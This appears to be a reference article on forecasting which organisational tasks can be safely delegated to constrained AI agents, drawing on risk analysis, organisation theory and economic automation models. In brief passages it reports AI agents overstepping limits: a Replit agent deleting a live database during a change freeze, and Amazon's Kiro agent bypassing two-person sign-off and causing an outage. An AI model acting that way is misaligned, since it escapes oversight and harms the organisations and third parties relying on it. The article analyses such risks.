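# Predicting which organisational tasks can be safely delegated to constrained AI agents

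## What would a forecast of safe delegation have to predict?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal and acts through tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot, by contrast, leaves the person to act on its answer. By late 2026 organisations were giving agents work that employees used to do, usually with limits on what the agents could access, spend or decide. Managers choosing what to delegate need a forecast of how this will go, as do insurers pricing the risk and regulators deciding where to look first. The forecast has to be about particular tasks, because an agent that books travel without trouble may do great damage with access to a database.

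### Tasks, agents and delegation

A task is a unit of work with an identifiable result, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In one morning, an accounts clerk may pay a bill, answer a supplier's complaint and correct a ledger entry. An employer can delegate the first task to an AI agent and leave the other two with the clerk, so a forecast for the whole job is too coarse to be much use.

Definitions of an AI agent vary, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, find that most describe a system that perceives and acts in some environment, on a user's behalf, over several steps. They measure autonomy by how much work the system completes between the points where a person is involved. Whoever deploys the agent sets that amount, so the same model can fail differently on the same task in different set-ups.

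Autonomy is different from capability and authority, though easily confused with both. Capability is how well an agent performs, usually measured on benchmarks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from autonomy and notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, authority concerns which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy concerns how independently it makes them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for what an agent can reach through its tools, permissions and connected systems. A constrained agent is one whose authority somebody has limited in advance, for example by permissions, spending caps, a fixed scope or required approvals. The same model could be allowed only to read invoices at one company and to pay them at another.

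Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out, while a person or organisation stays accountable for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it differently, as also transferring responsibility and accountability. That definition may suit chains in which agents pass work to people and to other agents, but it seems wrong for an employer handing work to software, since an agent cannot repay a loss or answer to a court. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) leaves accountability with the organisation that delegates, and adds the sensible rule that an agent should get no more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for.

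By late 2026, agents could do a great deal of office work, though their performance was uneven. They wrote and ran code, operated ordinary software through its screens and made purchases with stored payment details. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, with gaps that no longer came down to simple errors or invented facts. The research group Epoch AI got a less favourable result when it gave models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested,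 including newer versions of both leaders, met the employee standard.

### An accounts office with five tasks

Imagine the accounts office of a company that makes kitchen equipment and buys from 400 suppliers. The office's work includes these five tasks.

- Matching invoices to orders. A supplier's invoice arrives. A clerk finds the purchase order, compares items, quantities and prices, checks that the goods came, and approves the invoice for payment.
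- Changing a supplier's bank details. A supplier writes that it has moved to another bank. A clerk confirms this and types the new account number into the supplier's record, and every later payment goes to the new account.
- Tracing a discrepancy across several systems. At the end of the month the ledger shows $14,300 more owing to a supplier than the supplier's own statement does. Someone goes through the ordering system, the warehouse records, the bank statements and old emails until the difference turns up.
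- Judging whether an odd request from an old supplier is genuine. A firm that has sold to the company for fifteen years suddenly asks for payment in advance, in a message that does not sound like the person who usually writes. It may come from an impostor, from a new employee, or from a supplier in trouble.
- Renegotiating with a supplier close to failure. The only maker of a certain heating element is running out of cash and wants higher prices and faster payment. The company has to settle how much to concede, what to ask for in return, and whether to start looking elsewhere.

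Software firms already sell agents to offices like this one. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a product that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders, signs up new suppliers and makes payments, and refers cases outside preset limits to a person for a decision. As a safeguard, such offices traditionally split the work so that whoever orders the goods does not also approve the invoice and send the money. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (PYMNTS, 2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments can bring those separate controls under a single identity.

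### Three forecasts

"Which tasks can we safely give to agents?" sounds like one question. Answering it takes three forecasts, and each needs its own evidence.

One kind of forecast predicts which tasks organisations will hand over. Managers' choices depend on wages, software prices, law and what competitors do, and surveys provide evidence about them. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 67% of finance teams already run AI in accounts payable, the function that pays suppliers, but only 39% have built the operating model to do so at scale. The first figure covers all AI, not only agents, and neither figure measures how often the software pays the wrong bill.

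A forecast of errors predicts how often an agent will produce a wrong result, on which tasks, and in which cases within a task. Tests and working records can inform this forecast.

The remaining forecast is of disasters, and it depends mostly on the task's surroundings: what else the agent's action sets off, how quickly, whether anyone notices, and whether anyone can undo it. Wang and colleagues recount two incidents that show how little this may have to do with the task's difficulty. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live production database during a freeze on all changes. Deleting a database takes a single command. The same year Amazon's Kiro agent, with a bug to fix, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.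 Firms readily hand over bug-fixing, but the agent's access allowed this repair to cause an outage for people who had never dealt with the agent.

A task can be easy to automate and still be dangerous to automate. Tomašev and colleagues list complexity, criticality (how bad failure would be), verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility as separate characteristics of a task. Their examples of irreversible actions include executing a trade and sending an email outside the company. Drafting that email takes nearly all the same skill but is reversible. Conversely, a long piece of research may be very hard for an agent but quite harmless if a person reads the draft and can throw it away.

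The three forecasts affect one another, which makes them harder to separate. If firms hold back their most dangerous tasks, the record of agents in use will make the technology look safer than it is. If agents make fewer errors, people may be less prepared for the ones that remain. Wang and colleagues cite an old finding from automation research that the better a system performs, the less ready a person is to take over when they eventually must.

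### Two meanings of "safe"

People use "safe" to mean either that the expected loss from delegating a task is no greater than from leaving it with the person who does it now, or that the worst case is tolerable.

A definition of risk from nuclear engineering shows how the two conditions relate. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability *p* and a damage *x*. Multiplying *p* by *x* for each scenario and adding up the products gives the expected loss, and delegation is safe in the first sense when

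expected loss with the agent ≤ expected loss with the person.

The second sense sets a size of loss *X* that the organisation, or the public, could not bear, and a ceiling *q* on its yearly probability:

probability of a loss of *X* or more in a year ≤ *q*.

Both calculations should count losses to outsiders, such as the customers in the Kiro outage. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare large loss with a frequent small one.

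Delegation can meet one condition and fail the other, as some invented figures for the accounts office show. The office changes bank details 100 times a year. A clerk gets one change in 50 wrong, and each mistake costs $10,000 before the supplier complains, for an expected loss of $20,000 a year. An agent gets one in 200 wrong, for an expected loss of $5,000. But the agent can also write to every supplier's record at once. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 each year that a forged instruction or a faulty update makes it replace all 400 account numbers just before a payment run, and $8 million leaves the company. That adds $8,000 to the agent's expected loss, bringing it to $13,000. This is still well below the clerk's, so delegation meets the first condition. But if the owners could not survive a loss of $5 million and will accept no more than one chance in 10,000 a year of suffering one,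 delegation fails the second condition, because the risk is ten times their limit.

An agent can also fail the first test and pass the second. Suppose a company handles 20,000 invoices a year and each mismatch costs $50. A clerk who mismatches 1% of them makes $10,000 worth of mistakes a year, and an agent that mismatches 2% makes $20,000 worth, so the agent fails the first test. But it passes the second if the bank stops its payments at $25,000 a day and a runaway would be obvious by the next morning, because the worst case is then losing one day's payments, which the company can afford.

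Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses both tests in a fixed order. Under its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a risk above a certain limit is in principle unacceptable whatever the benefits, and below the limit the regulator weighs costs against benefits. The limit is there because cost-benefit reasoning alone sets no upper bound on risk. For a major industrial site, HSE proposes to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. That figure applies only to such sites, but the order of the tests carries over well enough to agents. HSE also notes that rules that start from worst cases can rest on scenarios with little resemblance to reality, and so block things that would have done good. The limit is also absolute, so a human clerk whom a good impostor could deceive might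 fail it too.

The worst case is much harder to forecast than the expected loss. Three months of work, or about 5,000 invoices, is enough to estimate roughly how often an agent mismatches an invoice. Mistakes with bank details happen once every two years, so they would take far longer to count. No record will include an event with one chance in 1,000 a year, yet in the bank-details example that event accounts for $8,000 of the agent's $13,000 expected loss. Even the expected loss therefore depends largely on an event nobody has seen. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which repeated trials can measure, from probability, which expresses a state of knowledge, and they add a residual category for scenarios no one has thought of. Any claim that an agent's worst case is tolerable is a probability in their sense, and it partly concerns those unimagined scenarios.

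### What counts as a disaster

A forecast of disasters needs a definition clear enough for two people to agree on whether an event qualifies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), defines an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. The paper gives no numbers and leaves each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

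Existing numerical thresholds for harm were set for other purposes. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, includes an event under its *Entry Criteria* if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance. The threshold of 100 affected is too low here, since one hospital's cancelled appointments could reach it. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition covers only certain conduct, such as help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of human control, so it would exclude an agent that shut the wrong valve through an ordinary mistake. For essential services, *Feedback on the Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance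 Report, OE-417* describes an American rule that requires power companies to report within six hours any loss of electricity to 50,000 or more customers for an hour or longer.

The definition that follows is this reference's own. A disaster is an event, or a series of events with a common cause, to which an AI agent's action or failure to act materially contributed, and which had at least one of these effects:

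- ten or more deaths;
- direct losses of $200 million or more, whoever bears them;
- 50,000 or more people without an essential service (electricity, water, emergency calls, hospital care or the means to make payments) for 24 hours or longer.

The threshold of ten deaths comes from EM-DAT. California's higher threshold would exclude accidents that any newspaper would call disasters, and the question here is which disasters come first. The financial threshold keeps California's ratio of $1 billion to 50 people, which is $20 million per person, or $200 million for ten. The third threshold is the same size as the one in the American power rule, but the duration is a day instead of an hour, because a reporting rule has to catch many events that end well. All three thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. For example, a trading firm's loss of $200 million of its own money would count, even though it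 would harm no community. People will argue more about "materially contributed" than about the numbers, especially where a person approved what the agent proposed.

Under this definition, the Replit deletion was not a disaster. The Kiro outage was too short to meet the third threshold, so it would count only if it cost $200 million. Losing the accounts office's $8 million would ruin the company but would not count either. Losses would reach $200 million only if the same fault hit at least 25 such companies, which could happen if they all bought the same agent.

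## How does organisation theory tell routine work from non-routine work?

People who forecast what agents will take over usually start by assuming that routine work is easy for agents. Organisation theorists have tried since the 1950s to work out what makes work routine, mostly to explain why factories, hospitals and government offices supervise their staff differently. Their distinctions apply fairly well to AI delegation, because a supervisor deciding how much freedom to give a clerk faces much the same problem as a manager setting an agent's permissions.

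### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon began with how people respond to events. When the alarm rings in a fire station, the crew carries out a long series of actions that nobody has to think up on the spot. March and Simon called such a series a performance program. A program can include choices, as long as somebody has settled in advance which condition leads to which response. For example, an accounts clerk may have to hold any invoice priced more than 2% above the order and ask the buyer about it. When no program fits, people have to search for possible responses and work out what each would lead to.

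In 1960, Simon developed this into a distinction between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions, which *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) quotes at length. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and has a definite procedure, so nobody has to treat each case as new. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential. Simon meant these as the ends of a continuum.

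"Consequential" does not fit well in that list, because a decision's importance has little to do with whether a procedure exists for it. Simon allowed that people may give a decision custom treatment just because it is so important. Changing a supplier's bank details is repetitive and has a procedure, but a mistake is expensive, so the task partly fits both of his categories. Gorry and Morton preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured", and their examples do not classify decisions by their stakes. They count an oil company's choice between large tankers, small tankers and pipelines as structured, although it is a matter of company strategy, because economic models can largely settle it.

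They also used Simon's division of a decision into three phases: finding a problem, devising possible responses, and choosing one. A decision is fully structured if rules cover all three phases. The phases help show where the difficulty lies in the harder accounts office tasks. A clerk can find the $14,300 discrepancy without any judgement by comparing the ledger with the supplier's statement, and the difficulty is in explaining it. Much of the difficulty with the old supplier's odd request is in noticing that it is odd, because a clerk who takes it for an ordinary message never gets as far as a decision. In the renegotiation, everybody can see the problem, but no rule supplies the options or picks the best.

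Decisions also move along the continuum. Gorry and Morton recall that in many companies a well-paid middle manager used to decide when to reorder stock, and that good judgement made a real difference to profits. By 1971, a formula made this decision better, on average, for standard items. Whether a decision counts as programmed therefore depends on what people know how to do at the time.

### Perrow's four kinds of work

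The sociologist Charles Perrow (1967), in *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations*, replaced the single continuum with two dimensions. He thought of every organisation as changing some raw material, such as steel, paper records or people. The first dimension is the number of exceptions, or cases that the usual procedure does not fit. The second is analysability, which is whether the worker can solve an exception by a known, logical procedure or has to rely on experience, judgement and sometimes guesswork.

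The two dimensions can vary independently. A firm that builds heavy machinery to order meets new problems with every customer, but its engineers can solve most of them by calculation. A maker of speciality glass meets fewer new problems, but when a batch goes wrong it may have to rely on someone who has seen a similar fault, because no manual covers it. Combining the dimensions gives four cells, and the last column shows where the five accounts office tasks fall.

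| Kind of work | Exceptions | Analysable? | Perrow's industrial example | Who has discretion | Accounts office task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Few | Yes | Bulk steel, screws and bolts | Nobody has much | Matching invoices; changing bank details |
| Engineering | Many | Yes | Heavy machinery | Technical staff | Tracing a discrepancy |
| Craft | Few | No | Speciality glass | Supervisors | Judging an odd request |
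| Non-routine | Many | No | Aerospace | Both groups | Renegotiating with a failing supplier |

Discretion is the freedom to choose among courses of action when the rules do not settle a case. Perrow considered how much discretion would go to the supervisors who run production and how much to the technical staff, such as engineers and schedulers, who plan and control it. In routine work he expected both groups to have little. Technical staff have power over supervisors because they write the plans, but both groups then follow those plans, in something close to the bureaucracy that Max Weber had described. In engineering work, supervisors still follow plans, while technical staff have discretion to solve problems as they come up. In craft work he expected supervisors to have the discretion, because technical staff cannot specify a skill that they cannot analyse, so the people close to the work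 have to decide. In non-routine work both groups have wide discretion and keep adjusting to what the other learns.

The scheme can also be applied outside factories, though less precisely. Teaching notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL) put custodial institutions in the same cell as mass production, most schools with craft work, and medical practice with engineering. The placement of medicine is debatable, since the work of a family doctor who sees thirty sore throats in a week may be more routine than it implies, and a psychiatrist's work may be less routine.

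Some of the accounts office placements are open to argument too. Tracing a discrepancy belongs with engineering because the cause differs nearly every month, but patiently comparing the records line by line will normally reveal it. The odd request belongs with craft if the task is "dealing with messages from suppliers", because few messages are strange and settling those that are takes experience. If the task is "dealing with strange messages", every case is an exception, which makes the task non-routine. The placement therefore depends on how broadly one defines the task, which Perrow's dimensions do not determine.

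The two routine tasks are the easiest to place in Perrow's 1967 scheme, but they also show that it leaves out the cost of errors. In the invented figures used earlier, mismatching an invoice costs $50 and paying into a wrong bank account costs $10,000. A manager who used the scheme as a guide to safe delegation would delegate both tasks on the same terms. Perrow wanted to explain how organisations arrange supervision, and he turned to catastrophic errors only later, in his theory of accidents.

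The distinction between routine and non-routine work is useful as a guide to what kind of limits an agent can work under. Where work is routine, somebody can write the agent's limits in advance, much as technical staff write plans for a steel mill. In craft and non-routine work, nobody can list beforehand what the agent will have to decide, so the organisation has to choose between setting loose limits and having the agent repeatedly send cases back to a person. Either may be acceptable, but sending cases back saves less labour than the organisation probably expected.

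### Taking one task out of the flow

A routine task can still be hard to separate from the work around it. James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) distinguishes three ways in which the parts of an organisation depend on each other.

With pooled interdependence, each part contributes to the whole and draws on it, but the parts need not deal with each other directly, as with two branches of a bank. With sequential interdependence, one part's output is the next part's input, as on an assembly line. With reciprocal interdependence, each part's output is the other's input. Thompson's example was an airline, whose maintenance crews supply flight operations with working aircraft and get back aircraft that need maintenance. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 6*, a sociology course page, matches these to the three technologies that Thompson called mediating (connecting customers, as a bank does), long-linked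 (a chain of steps) and intensive (using whatever skills the case turns out to need, as a hospital does).

Thompson paired each kind of interdependence with a method of coordination. Standard rules are enough for pooled work, sequential work needs a plan or schedule as well, and reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, in which people exchange information as they work. Mutual adjustment takes the most communication and effort, so he expected organisations to group reciprocally dependent jobs first, so that people who must constantly adjust to one another work near each other.

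The type of interdependence affects how easily a company can give an agent one task. Suppose two clerks match invoices, one for suppliers A to M and the other for N to Z. Their work is pooled, so the company could give one clerk's share to an agent, provided the agent followed the same rules. But matching as a whole is one step in a sequence that runs from the order through the warehouse to the payment. An agent that did all the matching would need the warehouse to record deliveries on time and in a form it could use, and its mistakes would affect whoever makes the payments. The renegotiation is reciprocal. The price that the company can offer depends on how many heating elements production needs, which depends on whether the designers can use a different part, which depends on the price. Giving an agent only the negotiation would split a group that Thompson expected an organisation to keep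 together.

Dependence also has a direction. Kiggundu (1983), in *Task Interdependence and Job Design*, separates the dependence a job initiates, where other people's work relies on it, from the dependence it receives, where it relies on theirs. Changing a supplier's bank details requires only a letter from the supplier and a confirmation, but every later payment to that supplier relies on the new number. The damage an error can do depends on how much other work relies on the task. A manager looking for tasks that are easy to detach might still choose this one because it needs little from others.

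### Measuring routineness

Perrow's dimensions are only useful for forecasting if different people would place the same work in the same cell. Researchers usually classify work by asking the people who do it. In *Measures of Perrow's Work Unit Technology*, Withey, Daft and Cooper (1983) compared the existing questionnaires and assembled a ten-item scale from them, covering exceptions and analysability. In McShane's *Does your job require an organic or mechanistic structure?*, a self-assessment adapted from this and other scales, people rate how far their job "has highly repetitive work activities" (exceptions) and how far it "provides a set of clearly known ways to do most work" (analysability).

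Withey, Daft and Cooper found that even in their improved scale, the analysability items did not distinguish well between work units. This is the more worrying weakness for delegation, because analysability concerns whether anyone could write the procedure down.

*A Framework for a Comparative Analysis of Library Work* (Lynch, 1974), an earlier study, shows in more detail how hard it is to measure routineness. Librarians in the early 1970s were asking which tasks were routine enough to delegate to a clerk and which needed a professional. Most studies assumed the answer, but Lynch tried to measure how routine the work was. She sent questionnaires to all full-time staff in fifteen departments of three large academic libraries and analysed 384 responses. The final scale had seven questions, including how often people met the same kinds of problems and whether they could learn enough to handle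 everything that came up.

Departments with the same function tended to score alike across the three libraries. The reference departments, which answer readers' questions, were at one end of the ranking, and circulation, which lends the books, was close to the other. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an agent's record in one company's accounts office may be a better guide to another company's accounts office than to the first company's sales department. But the differences between departments were small. When Lynch compared fourteen departments with one cataloguing department, only four differed from it by more than chance would explain. She concluded that most of the work was predictable and routine whatever the department, though she thought a finer measure might show larger differences.

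In her figures, differences between departments account for only about 9% of the variation in scores, and the other 91% is among people in the same department. Some of that 91% is noise, because the seven questions agreed with one another rather poorly. The scale's reliability was 0.55, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Some of it is presumably real, because a department employs clerks and professionals who do different things. A department's average is therefore a poor guide to any one job in it, and a worse guide to any one task.

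Lynch also found that asking people directly whether their work is routine can measure how they feel about their jobs instead. Questions about monotony, variety and boredom produced a very consistent scale, with a reliability of 0.9, but its scores correlated more strongly with job satisfaction and morale than with the questions closest to Perrow's theory. A bored expert or a contented clerk could therefore give misleading answers. A company that surveys its staff to find tasks for agents may get a list of the tasks people dislike.

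### Discretion in public offices

Scholars of public administration were among the first to apply these ideas to AI, because discretion was already one of their main subjects. Officials who decide on benefits or licences have to apply general rules to particular people, and lawmakers cannot anticipate every case.

Bullock (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy*, sorted tasks by complexity and uncertainty, which are similar to Perrow's dimensions. He expected AI to suit tasks that are low on both, people to keep those that are high on both, and the two to share those in between to varying degrees. Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, used the term "artificial discretion" for cases where AI makes, or helps to make, the non-trivial decisions in a task that officials used to make by their own judgement. They thought it could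 make such decisions cheaper, better and possible on a larger scale, but they had serious concerns about its fairness, whether managers could control it, and whether the public would accept it. They compared it task by task with human discretion, which has its own drawbacks and biases.

Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) examined how AI affects officials' discretion in two very different cases, health insurance auditing and policing. They placed organisations on a line from street-level to system-level bureaucracy. At the street level, officials deal with people face to face and make the decisions. At the screen level, in the middle, they decide within what a computer system presents. At the system level, software handles most cases, and the people who design it hold most of the discretion. AI's effect on discretion did not rise or fall steadily along this line, which contradicts the simple rule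 that officials decide less as an office automates more, though two cases are too few to establish a different rule. They also suggested that AI may speed up the move towards the system level, even in organisations that had resisted it.

In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (2026), Putri and Syahrina review 21 empirical studies from five public sectors. They argue that automation's effect on discretion depends on how standardised officials' decisions already were before the software was introduced, which is roughly what Perrow's scheme would predict. Many of the systems studied were scoring tools or coded rules, which do much less than current agents.

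Employment services fit the argument best. Their officials sort job seekers into categories, a repetitive task with set criteria, and software took over most of the decision. In Poland, officials could override the system but did so in fewer than 4% of cases. In policing, by contrast, decision-makers in a Dutch security case treated the system's output as advice and insisted that human judgement come first. In the courts, software took over part of case preparation, and judges kept the final decision.

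Social welfare fits less well. Putri and Syahrina class officials' discretion there as curtailed, as in employment services, even though the review describes the work as value-laden and dependent on context, which would suggest broad discretion. Officials often handle only unusual cases, such as conflicting records and appeals. In a child welfare system in the United States, 80% of practitioners said that the algorithm contradicted their expertise. Portugal's employment service is an exception in the other direction. Its staff kept a great deal of discretion over a task much like the Polish one, because the system was immature and relied on data from 2009 and 2010. Discretion evidently depends on the quality of the software and what the employer decides to impose, as well as on the nature of the work.

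The evidence is also uneven, with 13 of the 21 studies on welfare and public health and only one each on policing and the courts, so the contrast between sectors rests partly on single cases. A loss of discretion also doesn't show that delegation succeeded. Polish officials may have accepted 96% of the system's decisions because the decisions were good, or because disagreeing was too much trouble. The court study did measure accuracy, and paralegals predicted the judge's decision correctly 67% of the time without the software and 48% of the time with it. The software's help was unreliable even though preparing a file looks more routine than deciding the case.

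### Where the classification breaks down

Perrow's cells and the questionnaires both describe work as people do it. A clerk who reports a clearly known way to match an invoice can read a smudged delivery note and telephone the warehouse, so the task may be analysable for the clerk but not for an agent that cannot make the call. Conversely, software that has learned from many thousands of past cases may handle one for which no employee could state a procedure. Economists have a related difficulty with their own definition of "routine" work as work that someone can write down as rules.

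A single task can also contain cases from several cells. Suppose that 95% of the company's 20,000 invoices a year match their orders. The remaining 1,000 might include part deliveries, duplicate bills and credits from a previous quarter, most of which a clerk can sort out by a known method. A few dozen may be puzzles, such as a bill from a firm that has taken over two suppliers and merged their accounts. The task is routine on average, but a forecast of errors has to focus on those 1,000 cases, and more on the puzzles than on the part deliveries.

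Changing bank details is worse in this respect, because a dangerous request may look exactly like an ordinary one. A good forgery is a polite letter with the right logo and a new account number. The clerk sees a routine case, and it becomes a craft case only if something makes the clerk suspicious. Counting exceptions does not help much, since the count includes only the exceptions somebody recognised.

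Staff also recognise and repair exceptions that they never write down. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) studied an accounts payable office and described staff piecing together the history of an order whose paperwork was incomplete, although the official procedure assumed that the documents were there. Part of their job was to make the file look as though the procedure had run smoothly. In the kitchen equipment company, a clerk may know that one supplier always bills freight separately and that another puts last year's order numbers on its invoices. She corrects for both without thinking about it, so the system records two matches and no exceptions.

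Repairs of this kind bias the forecast by making the work look more routine than it is, both in the company's records and perhaps in the clerk's own answers to a questionnaire, since people often stop noticing what they do every day. An agent given the work because of those records will face the same exceptions without the clerk's knowledge of how to handle them.

Staff also work around automated systems, and not always for the better. In the American child welfare case that Putri and Syahrina review, some caseworkers altered the scores they entered to get foster carers higher payments. In the records, the system would appear to have applied its rules consistently, but an agent trained or tested on them would be trained or tested partly on the caseworkers' own views of what carers deserved.

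The practical remedy is to watch the work before classifying it. For a month, clerks in the accounts office could note every invoice they fix by hand and how they knew what to do. At 20,000 invoices a year, the office handles about 1,700 in a month, enough to show whether clerks fix 1% or 10% of them by hand. Bank details change too rarely for a month of notes to show much about those changes.

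## Which tasks do economic models expect firms to automate, and have firms done so?

Economic models usually assume that a firm will automate a task when using a machine costs less than paying a worker. These models forecast which tasks firms will automate, and were not meant to forecast errors or disasters. They are still useful for studying safety because they indicate where the pressure to delegate will be strongest.

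### Routine work as work with written rules

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tried to explain which kinds of work computers had changed. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understood its rules well enough to write the program.

They also separated manual work from work with information and people. They expected computers to replace workers in routine tasks of both kinds, such as sorting parts or keeping records. In non-routine work, they expected computers to make workers more productive at tasks involving information and people, such as legal writing or managing others, but to have little effect on manual tasks, such as cleaning or driving a truck. American employment from 1960 to 1998 fitted these predictions fairly well. Work shifted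 away from routine tasks, and it shifted fastest in the industries that computerised fastest.

Perrow's "routine" differs from the economists' because it depends partly on how many exceptions a worker meets. For the economists, exceptions matter only if the rules fail to cover them. Tracing a discrepancy is engineering work in Perrow's scheme, but much of it is routine in the economists' sense, because comparing four sets of records line by line is easy to program. Perrow might well have called office cleaning routine, because a cleaner meets few surprises and knows how to deal with them. Autor, Levy and Murnane counted it as non-routine, because the work relies on eyesight and common sense that nobody could put into a program.

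Their definition suited software that people write by hand. A language model learns from examples, so it can attempt tasks whose rules nobody has stated. Later economic models therefore treat a machine's ability as a matter of degree and compare it with the machine's cost.

### The assignment rule

The best-known of these models comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2026), in *Tasks at work*, review the theory and the evidence that have grown up around it. Production consists of many tasks, and the firm assigns each one to capital (machines and software) or to labour, whichever is cheaper. In its simplest form, a machine does task i when

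R/A_K(i) < W/A_L(i).

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the cost of using one unit of capital for an hour. Here the unit is an agent, with its software, computing and upkeep.
- A_K(i) is the amount of task i that the agent completes in an hour.
- W is the hourly cost of a worker.
- A_L(i) is the amount of task i that the worker completes in an hour.

Each side of the inequality is therefore the cost of completing one unit of the task. Suppose that in the accounts office a clerk costs $30 an hour and matches 12 invoices an hour, while an agent costs $20 an hour and matches 40. The agent costs $0.50 per invoice ($20/40) and the clerk costs $2.50 ($30/12), so the firm assigns the task to the agent and saves $40,000 a year on 20,000 invoices.

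Equivalently, a firm should give task i to a machine when A_K(i)/A_L(i) is greater than R/W, that is, when the machine's productivity relative to a person's exceeds its relative price. Since R and W are the same for every task, firms should automate first where machines are most productive compared with people. If a machine cannot do a task at all, as was the case for all non-routine work in 2003, A_K(i) is zero, the machine's cost per unit is infinite, and a person keeps the task.

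The rule also implies that low wages protect jobs. If the clerk cost $5 an hour, matching an invoice by hand would cost about $0.42, and the firm would keep the clerk. However, Anthropic (2026) reports that users of its model Claude in lower-income countries tend to hand over work more completely, even after adjusting for the kinds of task they bring. This finding, from the June edition of its regular Economic Index, does not refute the rule, because a user who asks for a whole document in one go has not necessarily replaced anybody. But it does suggest that wages are a poor guide to how people delegate once they have the software.

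### Exposure scores and how they turned out

Applying the rule to a whole economy would require A_K(i) for thousands of tasks. Nobody has those figures, so researchers ask people, and lately language models, to rate what machines could do. Most start from O*NET, an American government database of the tasks in about a thousand occupations. An exposure score is an estimate of how much of a job's task list AI could do or speed up.

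Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the most famous early forecast, *The Future of Employment*, in 2013. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine characteristics of each occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it needed. When they applied the model to 702 occupations, they estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk, meaning it was in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%.

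In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs computers could technically do, perhaps within a decade or two, but many readers took this as a prediction that half of all jobs would disappear. Ten years later the United States had more jobs than in 2013 and an unemployment rate below 4%. The estimate was also too high, partly because it rated whole occupations. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise using survey data on individual workers' tasks, and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk. People with the same job title do different things, and most of them do at least some tasks that are hard to automate.

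Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is a better test than the total, because it does not depend on the time horizon. They gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, accountants and auditors 94%, and developers of software applications about 4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.3 million American accountants and auditors in 2012 and about 1.5 million in 2022. Meanwhile, software development became the work that people delegate most to AI agents.

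In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes, with no loss of quality. In the middle version of their score, a task counted as 1 if a chat assistant alone could do this, one half if it would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. They estimated that about 80% of American workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected.

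A rater might give the accounts office a 1 for handling the old supplier's odd message, because a clerk can paste it into a chat assistant. Matching invoices, changing bank details and tracing a discrepancy would each get 0.5, because they need software connected to the company's records. The renegotiation would get 0. With equal weights, the office scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/5, or 0.5. Like Perrow's scheme, the score treats matching invoices and changing bank details the same, regardless of what mistakes in each would cost.

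Scores of this newer kind seem to rank occupations reasonably well but overstate how much AI does. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 sets of answers to the respondents' own usage. People in occupations with higher scores on a widely used theoretical measure tended to report that AI could do more of their work. But the theoretical scores were higher than what people reported, which was in turn higher than the share of tasks that appeared in Claude's usage records. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees. If anything, this should have made the gap between theory and experience smaller than it is among workers in general.

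### Why tasks cannot be priced one at a time

The assignment rule and the exposure scores both assume that automating one task does not affect the case for automating the others. An exposure score, for example, is a sum of separate task ratings. Two recent models drop this assumption in different ways.

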